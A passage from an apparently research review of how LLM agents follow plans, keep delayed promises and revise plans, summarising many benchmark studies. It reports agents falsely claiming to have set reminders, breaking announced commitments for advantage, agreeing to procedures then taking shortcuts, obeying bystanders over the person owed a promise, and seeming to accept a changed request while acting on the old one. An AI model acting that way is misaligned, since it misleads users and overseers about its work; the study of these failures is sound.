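Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training. The DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching and never reached validation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the bugs' difficulty and unfamiliarity both lowered compliance. The comparison can't separate the two effects, and it covers only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix under the standard plan.

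### Repeating the plan

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders must have helped the other three in some way that the compliance score does not measure. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from straying into unrelated directories. A reminder of the goal alone might have had the same effect, but none of the eight settings tested that.

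Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, had a coding agent write a plan at the start and gave it a tool for editing the plan. Before every turn, the scaffold added the latest version to the prompt as a reminder. For comparison, they ran the same agent without the tool, the reminders or any instruction to plan.

The weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, fixed 25.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the plan and 13.6% without it. It had edited nothing by the end of 68.6% of its runs without the plan and 27.8% with it. Three stronger models did slightly worse with the plan, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The plan made the two strongest models about 30% cheaper to run, mostly because they checked less after their edits. Fan and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' actions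 matched their plans. But the plan evidently affected when the agents stopped, perhaps because they treated a fully ticked list as a cue to finish.

### Showing one step at a time

An agent is unlikely to skip ahead in a plan if it can see only the current step. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested this with written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods or verifying a corporate customer. In one condition, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server gave the model one step and withheld the next until the model reported that it had finished the current one.

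Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools the procedure required. By that standard, giving the agent the procedure one step at a time raised adherence from 76% to 95% for Ministral 3 8B, the smallest of four models, and from 95% to 99% for Kimi K2.5, the strongest.

When the prompt contained the whole procedure for the customer-verification task, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs in which the agent had not carried out the prescribed checks. Grading only the answers would have counted these runs as successes, which is why adherence is worth measuring separately. Giving the agent the procedure one step at a time cut the share to between 0% and 8%.

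The size of the improvement depends on the threshold. If a run must include every expected tool to count as adherent, step-by-step delivery lowers adherence for two of the models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Schabert and Peters distrust this stricter test because the benchmark does not list which tools each task needs. Their objection is fair, but it also limits what the looser test can establish.

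Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points in three of the four models. Ministral gained 2.3 points, which could be chance. The largest losses came in procedures with branches, where the right choice at one step depends on what comes later. On Bratman's account, plans are useful partly because later steps constrain earlier ones. An agent that sees only one step cannot use those constraints.

### Plans that agents write themselves

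A model might follow its own plan more easily, since it can choose steps that suit its habits. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In the first of three conditions, the agent worked in a ReAct loop with no explicit plan. In the second, the model chose a type of plan, wrote a plan of that type, and then worked in the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, the scaffold ran a control program built for the type of plan the model chose.

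There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps that the agent does not revise. In a sequential plan, the agent does one step at a time and may revise the rest. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, which the scaffold assigns to separate workers. In a search plan, the model writes up to four alternative plans, the scaffold runs each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best run.

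A rule-based checker compared agents' actions with a plan that they had in context but were not forced to follow. It counted the plan as preserved if every step it could check appeared in the written order, with any number of extra actions in between. The share of runs that preserved the plan ranged from 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified, to 68%, for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. Longer plans were preserved less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 preserved 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% with more than ten.

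A steady rate of missed steps would account for most of the decline with plan length, even if agents followed later steps as closely as earlier ones, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with an independent 80% chance of matching each step would preserve about 41% of four-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. Tasks with longer plans are probably also harder.

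The checker is also only a rough guide. Two people judged whether 100 of the household runs had preserved their plans, and they agreed on 71. This gives a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In the study of programming agents, the kappa for labelling phases was 0.99, so it seems much easier to tell what kind of thing an agent is doing than whether it is still following a particular plan.

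A more basic problem is that the checker compared agents' actions with the original list of steps, even though agents with sequential plans are allowed to revise the remaining steps. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans for household tasks were sequential. In one run, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then look for a second pillow. Both pillows were on the same armchair, so the agent did not need a second search. Checking against the original steps can penalise an agent for leaving out a step that is no longer needed.

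### What enforcement adds

Oota and colleagues found large gains when the scaffold enforced a plan. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in context only | Model's chosen type, enforced | Predefined list, enforced | Best single type, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 55.6 | 91.8 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 (search) |
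| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 | 58.0 (search) |

Having a plan in context made little difference. When the best control program used one type of plan for every task, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. When the scaffold instead enforced the type that the model had chosen, DeepSeek-V4 reached 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench Verified.

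Repeated attempts also contributed to the 92%, because a search plan gave the agent a little over three tries per household task. To control for this, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge pick the best run. That raised success on ALFWorld only to 53%, so extra attempts cannot explain most of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the same procedure reached 41%, close to the 44% reached with hierarchical plans, which used more tokens than an ordinary run.

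It isn't clear that the gains come from keeping to the plan. The predefined type does this most plainly, because the agent writes a list and the scaffold works through it. Compared with a plan in context, it did somewhat better on ALFWorld, about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and ten points worse on WebArena. The types that did best also split up the work or try several routes. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold guaranteed the order of the hierarchical agent's steps, but the agent completed only about 2 of the 14 it had planned for a typical bug before it ran out of its allowance. It still fixed more bugs than any other type.

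The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each type the same, success barely changed. DeepSeek-V4 scored 72% on ALFWorld and would have scored about 75% with shuffled choices. Always using the best single type beat the model's own choices in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Letting DeepSeek-V4 reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score to 66%, though adding worked examples raised it to 81%.

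Better choices of type might not help an agent complete many more tasks. Oota and colleagues calculated how many tasks an agent would complete if it always picked a type that worked. Three attempts with the best single type completed about as many.

Some agents fail to use a plan they could have written. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on puzzles such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital beds, while a hidden formal model checked every move. The language models were old, and the best was GPT-4o, from 2024. GPT-4o solved 78% of the solvable puzzles when it reasoned first and then wrote out a complete plan, but only 40% when it acted as an agent, choosing moves through tools.

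The agent had enough calls to look up the whole task, write the same plan and carry it out, so acting did not have to be harder than planning. Part of the gap between the two comes from the reasoning prompt, since GPT-4o solved 58% when asked for a plan directly. The rest probably arises because the agent chose moves one at a time without a complete plan, and a single illegal move ended the run. Newer reasoning models may not have this weakness.

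### Revision, forgetting and habit

One way to avoid penalising good revisions is to score the agent against its latest plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate model judges for plan quality and plan adherence, and counts a step that follows a revised plan as adherence. The invoice agent would not be penalised for switching to a short script when the package is missing, as long as it updated its plan to include the switch.

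However, an agent could get a perfect adherence score by rewriting its plan every time it strayed. Jia and colleagues partly deal with this by having the quality judge check whether a new plan addresses whatever prompted the change. Adherence means little without this check on plan quality. Oota and colleagues' agents completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld with the sequential control program, which could rewrite the remaining steps, but DeepSeek-V4 solved only 63% of the tasks.

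An agent that departs from its plan without rewriting it may have forgotten the plan or decided not to follow it. If forgetting were the cause, departures should be more common in long runs and less common with reminders. Neither pattern held generally among the programming agents. Devstral-small had the longest runs, averaging about 86 distinct actions, and complied best, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 15 and often skipped phases. Reminders slightly improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and had little effect on the others'.

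GPT-5 mini kept skipping the phase of reproducing the bug even when the plan was restated every five steps, so forgetting probably doesn't explain it. It skipped that phase mostly on easy bugs, where the bug report often contains enough information to locate the fault. This looks more like a reasonable judgement about when reproduction is worth doing, or a habit with the same effect.

An agent's habits can lead it to match a plan as well as depart from it. Devstral-small kept to its usual order when the plan reversed reproduction and patching, so the plan explains little of its high compliance. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading to patching both under the reversed plan and with no plan, so its apparent obedience may be habit too. The scoring of the reversed plan may also have been unfair. If the researchers kept their usual labels, a test written after the patch counted as validation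 rather than reproduction, and even a perfectly obedient agent could not have scored 1.

Other behaviour did change with the plan, which is better evidence of its influence. When the plan called for running the project's existing tests first, GPT-5 mini consistently did so, whereas Devstral-small looked around the code first. The DeepSeek models tended to stop after patching when they had no plan, and reproduction became less common when the plan left it out. These effects are partial and vary by model.

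An adherence score would be more informative if it subtracted the score the same agent gets against the same plan without having seen it. Liu and colleagues' runs without a plan make that comparison possible for bug fixing. Oota and colleagues applied their checker only to agents that had the plan, so some of the matches they counted may be coincidence. One of their household plans was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. An agent with no plan would do much the same, because it has to pick up the mug before it can clean it.

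## Do agents later do what they said they would do?

An agent may follow a plan already under way only because each step leads to the next. Its current work is less likely to prompt it to act on a delayed intention, so a delayed intention tests commitment more directly. Suppose the invoice agent has fixed the bug and tells the user that it will check the first real invoices tomorrow morning. It then works on other things, and the next morning nothing in that work prompts it to check. If it checks anyway, its earlier decision is probably the reason.

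An agent that promises to check the invoices the next morning could fail to do so for three reasons. The scaffold may not run it that morning. It may run but have no memory of the promise, because the conversation was closed or compacted overnight. Or it may remember the promise but wrongly conclude that it no longer holds because a passing colleague said not to bother. Misjudging whether the promise still holds can also lead the agent to check the invoices after the user has cancelled the request.

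### Promises an agent cannot keep

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an agent's tools and scaffold gave it no way to keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty promise if it offers to send a reminder tomorrow. Unlike a broken promise, an empty one can be detected as soon as the agent makes it, from the reply and a description of the system. The researchers also counted two related failures. An agent may say it has set a reminder when it hasn't, or promise a reminder but never call its reminder tool.

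The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as reminding the user to pay the rent, reporting when a software test finishes, or remembering a shellfish allergy for next time. They gave each request to four small open models in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only tools like a clock and a calculator, which do nothing once the conversation ends. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff.

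With no tools and no information about when they would next run, the small models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty promises in 37.2% and falsely reporting completed actions in 8.7%. The failure rate was 32.8% with the basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with access to staff and 14.8% with a scheduler. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked. It also judged every reply in the study, including its own, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. When Tang and colleagues discounted every failure that human checkers might dispute, the small models' rate was still at least 31.5%.

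The 45.9% figure depends on the mix of requests, so it does not estimate how often users receive empty promises. Including results for a customer-support version of the agent, models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time but only 19% of requests to monitor something. The researchers found no usable requests in public chat logs and wrote about half of the set from templates. Models failed on 26% of the requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands.

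Telling the small models that they ran only when the user sent a message cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A firmer instruction, to call the right tool or admit that they could not help, cut the rate by 40.6 percentage points without tools and 4.4 points with a scheduler. It also made models with a scheduler refuse more requests that they could have met. Having a checker flag bad replies for rewriting reduced failures the most, by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler. Rewriting makes the reply honest by removing the promise, but the user still has no reminder.

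### What has to outlast the conversation

An agent can keep a promise after a conversation ends only if it has a record of the promise and something starts it running again. The model provides neither, since making a promise does not change its weights and its context may be gone by morning. A scheduler entry can provide both, but a memory file provides only the record, so the invoice agent would find its promise in the morning only if the user happened to message the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between requests, calls the stored record of when an agent should act "trigger state".

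Even with a scheduler, the small models failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures leave out replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time. They may be too low, because Tang and colleagues counted any call to a suitable tool as a success, even one that set the reminder for the wrong day.

Once the reminder is set, keeping the commitment depends in large part on the scaffold, but the model still has to recognise what is due and do it.

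### Acting at the right moment

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to act on an earlier intention at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it by taking agents through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 delayed tasks is due. A task might be to take medication at 21:00, or to book an appointment when a slot opens on a website that the agent has to remember to check. Some tasks carry over from an earlier day, some are rescheduled or cancelled, and the menu of actions includes decoys.

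The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due actions the agent took, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of actions it took that were not due. An agent that took 50 of the 81 due actions and 20 that were not due would score $100/(100+20+31)$, or about 66%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% with no special support. Their average was highest, at 65.1%, when they could choose to receive periodic prompts to check for changes, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% in that setup. In every setup, agents completed no more than half of the tasks carried over from earlier days and no more than 17% of those that required checking a source other than the clock. Prompting agents automatically every 30 minutes raised total unnecessary actions from 199 to 489. Keeping a to-do list reduced the total to 134, but agents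 then completed slightly fewer of the carried-over tasks. With only seven such tasks per model, that difference could be chance.

These scores do not show whether an agent forgot a task or remembered it but failed to notice that it was due. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says they have arrived, at which point the model should remind them about the cello. In a matched version, the user simply asks where the cello is. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could usually recall such information when asked but often failed to bring it up unprompted. In conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, it answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell to under 40%, from over 90% when it saw only the relevant turns.

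A user who mentions a cello has not asked for a reminder, though, so a model that stays silent has not broken a promise. Adding an explicit request brings the test closer to a delayed intention. It also raised GPT-4.1's success rate on scenarios like this one from 57% to 100% in short conversations and from 32% to 81% in conversations of 40,000 tokens.

A stronger model had the opposite problem. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the reminders needed in short conversations. But when the need had passed, for instance because the user had already dealt with the issue, it stayed silent only 44% of the time. A fair test of delayed intentions therefore needs cases where the agent should do nothing. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes four versions of each scenario. In one the agent should act, and in the others there is no opportunity to act, something has already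 resolved the need, or the need never arose.

Models can also fail to follow instructions within a single reply. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave models formatting instructions along with extra work such as arithmetic problems. The models rarely broke a rule against using certain words, which applies throughout the reply, but they often left out a phrase they had been told to end with. A reminder restored compliance to between 90% and 100%, but the prompts with reminders also omitted the original writing task, so the lighter workload may explain part of the improvement.

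### Keeping a record of intentions

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, had agents record each intention as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on the simulated week from 67.7% to 82.9%, and the agent no longer missed any tasks carried over from earlier days. Six ordinary memory systems, which retrieve notes that resemble the current situation, lowered its score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. Such notes can describe tasks that are not due or that the user has since cancelled.

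*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels the request. An agent with one of the ordinary memory systems proposed the call too early, then again after the cancellation. The researchers' own system dropped the intention and stayed silent.

Bei and colleagues' system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the simulated week from 52.2% to 76.0%, although feedback from the scorer after each simulated day may account for some of this. The score fell by only about two points when they made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event. The model could probably still find the discarded intentions in its context. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from judging better when to act rather than from remembering more.

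### Who can cancel a promise

On Bratman's account, an agent may drop its own intention for a good enough reason. The decision to drop a promise, however, belongs partly to someone else. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respect this in a simulated workplace chat. In one scenario, Alice asks the team's assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone then cancels the request, and a later message announces that the agenda is final.

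Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by the operator's policy, can release the assistant from its promise. If a colleague reports that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask Alice. In some runs, Alice cancels the request herself and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead. The assistant should ignore the colleague's instruction. The researchers tested six models with and without a paragraph of instructions on who may cancel. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model made a mistake, first without the instructions and then with them.

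| Model | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped the promise after an invalid one | Acted when a bystander revived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 94 → 89 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 100 → 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 67 → 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 72 → 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 72 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 8 → 0 |

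Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation but booked the room a few turns later, because they kept track of the promise but not its cancellation. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely did this, but they accepted cancellations too readily. When a colleague of Alice's told them directly not to book the room, and they had no instructions about who could cancel, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall figure is lower because it usually checked with Alice when the colleague only hinted at a cancellation.

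Agents dropped some promises because they forgot them. Llama failed to act in 64% of runs where nobody had cancelled anything, so its 61% in the table is not evidence that it obeyed the wrong person.

The instructions corrected most of the larger models' mistakes about who could cancel. They did little to help the smaller models that acted after a valid cancellation, and GPT-6 Luna made this mistake more often with the instructions than without them. They also did not stop Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma from obeying a bystander who revived the promise.

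Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a ledger of their promises, including whether each was still open. Without the instructions, the ledger cut Gemma's rate of acting after a valid cancellation from 53% to 4%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 67% to 6%. But the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then followed those entries. Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B became much more likely to drop a promise when the wrong person cancelled it.

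Combining the ledger with the instructions worked best. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of runs correctly, up from 49% with the instructions alone. The other four models also improved, but their gains were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Gemma still acted on promises after they were validly cancelled 53% of the time with no ledger, and 74% of the time when the researchers supplied one that named only the person owed each promise. This ledger continued to list cancelled promises as open. Adding the cancellations to it cut the rate to 32%.

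An agent should also reconsider a promise that has become impossible to keep, but it first needs to check that it really is impossible. When a colleague claimed that the room was closed, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the claim in 65% of runs without the instructions and Qwen3.8-27B in 56%. The other four models did so in at most 35%.

### Breaking a promise without an excuse

An agent can also break a promise that is still in its context, that it is able to keep, and that it has not been released from. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play simple games in which each player announces a move and then chooses one privately. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly when it benefited them, and their reasoning text usually did not acknowledge breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announced moves, so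 the experiment shows how little a stated commitment binds the models, but not whether they abandon their own intentions.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to open files one at a time. The model agreed in all ten sessions but took a shortcut in every one. Across the study's experiments, removing the tools that made such shortcuts possible raised compliance from 0% to 75%. The models could follow the procedure, but agreeing to it did little to make them do so when an easier way was available.

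## Do agents change their plan well when circumstances change?

An agent may need to change its plan because something in the world changes, such as a tool failing or a price rising, or because the user alters the request halfway through. In either case, the agent has to notice the change, revise the parts of the plan it affects, and leave the rest alone. It can fail at any of these, and leaving the rest alone matters most when some of the finished steps are hard to undo.

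### A cancelled flight

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon that starts on Friday morning. The agent books a flight that lands at noon on Thursday, a nonrefundable hotel room, a taxi from the airport, a table for dinner with a client that evening, and a conference ticket. Then the airline cancels the flight, and the next one lands at 9 p.m.

*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) distinguishes two ways to respond to changed circumstances. Planning from scratch ignores the old plan and builds a new one from the goal and the present situation. Plan repair changes as little of the old plan as possible.

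| Booking | What it needs from the flight | Plan repair | Planning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | | Replaces it | Replaces it |
| Hotel, already paid for | Arrival at any time on Thursday | Keeps it and warns the hotel of a late arrival | May choose another hotel, nearer the airport |
| Taxi | The landing time | Moves it to 9.30 pm | Books a new one |
| Dinner | Arrival before Thursday evening | Moves it to Friday | Books a new one, perhaps elsewhere |
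| Conference ticket | Arrival before Friday morning | Keeps it | Keeps it if the planner knows about it |

Planning from scratch doesn't have to waste the room. If the planner's input shows that the room is already paid for, and a second room counts as an extra expense, the planner will usually keep the first one. But planning from scratch doesn't itself carry that information over from the old plan. A language model usually still has the old bookings in its context, so its new plan may either reuse or ignore them.

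One measure of how far a new plan $\pi'$ departs from an old plan $\pi$ is the plan-stability distance, which counts the actions that appear in only one of them:

$$d(\pi',\pi) = |\pi' \setminus \pi| + |\pi \setminus \pi'|$$

The repair replaces three actions, so its distance is 6. Changing the hotel too would make it 8. Distance gives the paid room no more weight than the taxi, so Babli and colleagues propose measuring how much the new plan reuses the resources booked in the old one. In their experiments with conventional planning programs that shared an environment, repairs guided by this reuse measure caused fewer failures for other agents.

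Full replanning is sometimes better than repair. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares methods for revising travel itineraries after cancellations and closures. When one thing went wrong, a repair program that used no language model nearly matched the best full replanner and kept much more of the accepted itinerary. But when several things went wrong together, full replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate. If no flight lands before the conference ends, the agent should probably cancel the trip. Tewari's model includes the option of abandoning the plan, which is best when the damage is severe and a new plan is worth too little.

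### Finding another route

An agent can repair a plan only if it finds a replacement for the step that failed. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hell or High Water* with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions, which the agent had to search. Every question had at least two solutions with no functions in common, one using a single function and another combining several. In half of the experiment, the scaffold disabled the first function the agent called to try to answer the question, then prompted the agent to try a different one.

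The models, which date from 2024, did much worse when this happened. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% correct to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Three open models lost between 19 and 29 percentage points. Larger models scored higher overall but were no more resilient.

The error message was explicit, so these agents were unlikely to miss the change. Their usual difficulty was finding the alternative. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the functions they needed never appeared in their search results. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, since even Gemini got more than a quarter of the questions wrong when every function worked. But a second experiment supports the same explanation. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the relevant functions, so it didn't need to search, disabling one did little harm.

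An agent may also find an alternative that breaks some other requirement. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, each with about forty hidden constraints. There might be no iron in the house, or the user might dislike tools that get very hot. The model learned of a constraint only by proposing a plan that broke it, and then had to revise the plan.

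GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% of tasks solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints in 91% of tasks but solved only 35%, because judges also rated whether the plan would work, and they rated many of its plans too low. On average across ten models, about 18% of tasks ended early because, twice in a row, the model broke only constraints it had already been told about.

Forgetting explains only part of the problem. When all the known constraints were listed at every turn, models met them more often, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. In another experiment, models received comments on the weaknesses of plans that already met every constraint. This raised the share of tasks solved by about 10 points, but the models' revisions often broke constraints that the original plans had met. The share of plans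 that met every constraint fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones.

Nobody carried out these written plans, and the constraints existed from the start. The experiment therefore tests how well models revise a plan as they learn more, but not whether they would notice a change in the world.

### Changes that nobody announces

Agents can miss a change because their context still holds the old facts. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent reads in a shop's settings file that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold to 50. When the user asks about an order of 60, the agent says it doesn't qualify. The agent reasoned correctly from what it had read, but it needed to read the file again.

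*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared announced and unannounced changes. Agents did travel tasks, such as choosing a hotel, in a fixed number of steps. They could use a separate tool for each step or a tool that combined several, and every tool had a price. A run counted as a success only if the agent used exactly the cheapest sequence of tools. Partway through, the agent might be told that a tool had failed or that the user's preferences had changed. Alternatively, prices might change or some combined tools might be removed without notice.

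GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks when nothing changed. Changing the prices lowered GPT-5's success rate by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version with changed prices, GPT-5 succeeded only 34.9% of the time. Disabling a tool lowered each model's rate by only 5 to 10 points, although it changed the best sequence more (by an average of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.38 for new prices).

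The researchers conclude that the price changes were harder because the agent had to detect them first. That is plausible, but new prices also require the agent to compare all the remaining sequences again, whereas a disabled tool only rules some out. Announcing the price changes in some runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

The exact-match score also makes the mistakes look more expensive than they were. In eight-step tasks without changes, GPT-5 missed the cheapest sequence a quarter of the time, but its runs cost on average only about 0.3 units more than the cheapest sequence, out of roughly 160 for a whole task.

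Reading the trajectories shows more directly what went wrong. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which the world changes while the agent works. In one, the agent has to buy the cheapest flight, but fares change before it finishes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. All four models that were also tested without the changes did better without them, so the changes account for at least some of the failures.

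Hui and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and found that many agents carried on with the old plan without checking the current state. Others noticed a problem but misread its cause. One mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to fix the fault. A third group adapted but stopped too soon. One of these agents moved resources to where they were needed but never checked whether there were enough. The equivalent in the Lisbon example would be booking the evening flight but forgetting the taxi.

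Newer models still struggle with such changes. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents in workspaces that change during the task. All 17 systems scored 0% on tasks where a tool or login session changed after work had begun, and on tasks where the evidence they relied on had gone out of date. When a hidden constraint came to light, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra 14.9%. Kimi K3 reached 63.5% in another category, so the benchmark isn't impossible throughout. It is unclear from a score of zero whether an agent missed the change or noticed it and responded badly.

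### When the user changes the request

A message from the user is hard to miss, so it mainly tests what the agent does next. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 website tasks and interrupted them 60% of the way through each one. The user added a missing detail, corrected a wrong one or withdrew an unnecessary one. The researchers also ran each agent without the interruption and scored that run against the final request.

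Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models from 2025 or earlier, completed about 55% of the tasks when the user sent a message adding a detail, compared with 13% when it never received the message. When the user sent a correction, it completed more than half of the tasks, compared with almost none without the correction. The other models completed between 23% and 44% of the tasks with added details. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the user's message.

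The agents clearly used the new information, but these figures don't show how much the interruption hurt their performance. Measuring that requires a comparison with an agent that had the full request from the beginning, since many of these tasks are hard even without an interruption. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) makes this comparison by giving the agent the final information at the start in one condition, and an earlier version followed by a correction partway through in the other. The final task is the same in both, so a lower score in the second condition would measure the difficulty of revising.

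One of Zou and colleagues' cases shows how an agent can accept a change without acting on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message while the map still had the old starting point, and it reported times for the wrong route. Someone who read only its messages could easily think it had understood. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point on the map and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

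The experiment gives only indirect evidence about whether agents throw away good work. In the 21 tasks with added details that Opus completed both with and without the message, it took about two fewer actions on average when it received the message, so it probably built on its earlier work rather than starting again.

### Which finished work to keep

Chowdhury (2026) tests this directly in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* by asking whether an agent should keep, patch or discard each finished step after the user changes the request. In one example, the agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three steps remain useful. If the user would now rather be near the airport, the agent has to redo the location filter and also the rating filter, because it was applied to hotels in the wrong area.

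A model that examines only the rating filter can easily miss this, because the user's rating requirement hasn't changed. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule can always get such cases right based only on a step's own requirement. The filter's requirement is the same whether or not the list before it is still good, so the rule must give the same answer in both cases and will either reuse a bad result or throw away a good one.

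Chowdhury proposes that the model classify the user's change once, and that an ordinary program then trace which steps depend on what changed. Chowdhury tested this on 1,080 changed requests built from CostBench's travel tasks. When every change was classified correctly, finishing the task cost 43% less than starting again, and the answers were always right. Keeping all the old work gave wrong answers in a third of cases.

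When GPT-4o judged each step separately, it never reused a bad result but achieved only 44% of the possible savings. It achieved 90% by classifying the change once, even when requests were worded less directly. On artificial tasks with more complicated dependencies, three models achieved 28%, 4% and 0% of the possible savings when they judged each step separately, and all three achieved 100% when they classified the change once.

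The method does not always have this advantage. On tasks adapted from STT-Arena, GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the savings by judging step by step, with one wrong answer in 150. The method also needs a record of which requirements each step relied on, which most agents don't keep. It doesn't cover actions that can't be undone, so it would not settle what to do about the hotel in Lisbon, since removing the booking from the plan would not recover the money.

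Chowdhury also ran GPT-5 on 120 changed tasks to test what its context should contain when it resumes. When it kept both its finished work and the full message history, it passed 11% of the time, no better than starting again. It passed 52% of the time when it kept the work but had a summary of what was done and what remained in place of the history. The old messages may have kept it working on the old request, but the summary listed what was left to do, which could also explain much of the improvement.

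## Why do agents persist with a plan that is failing?

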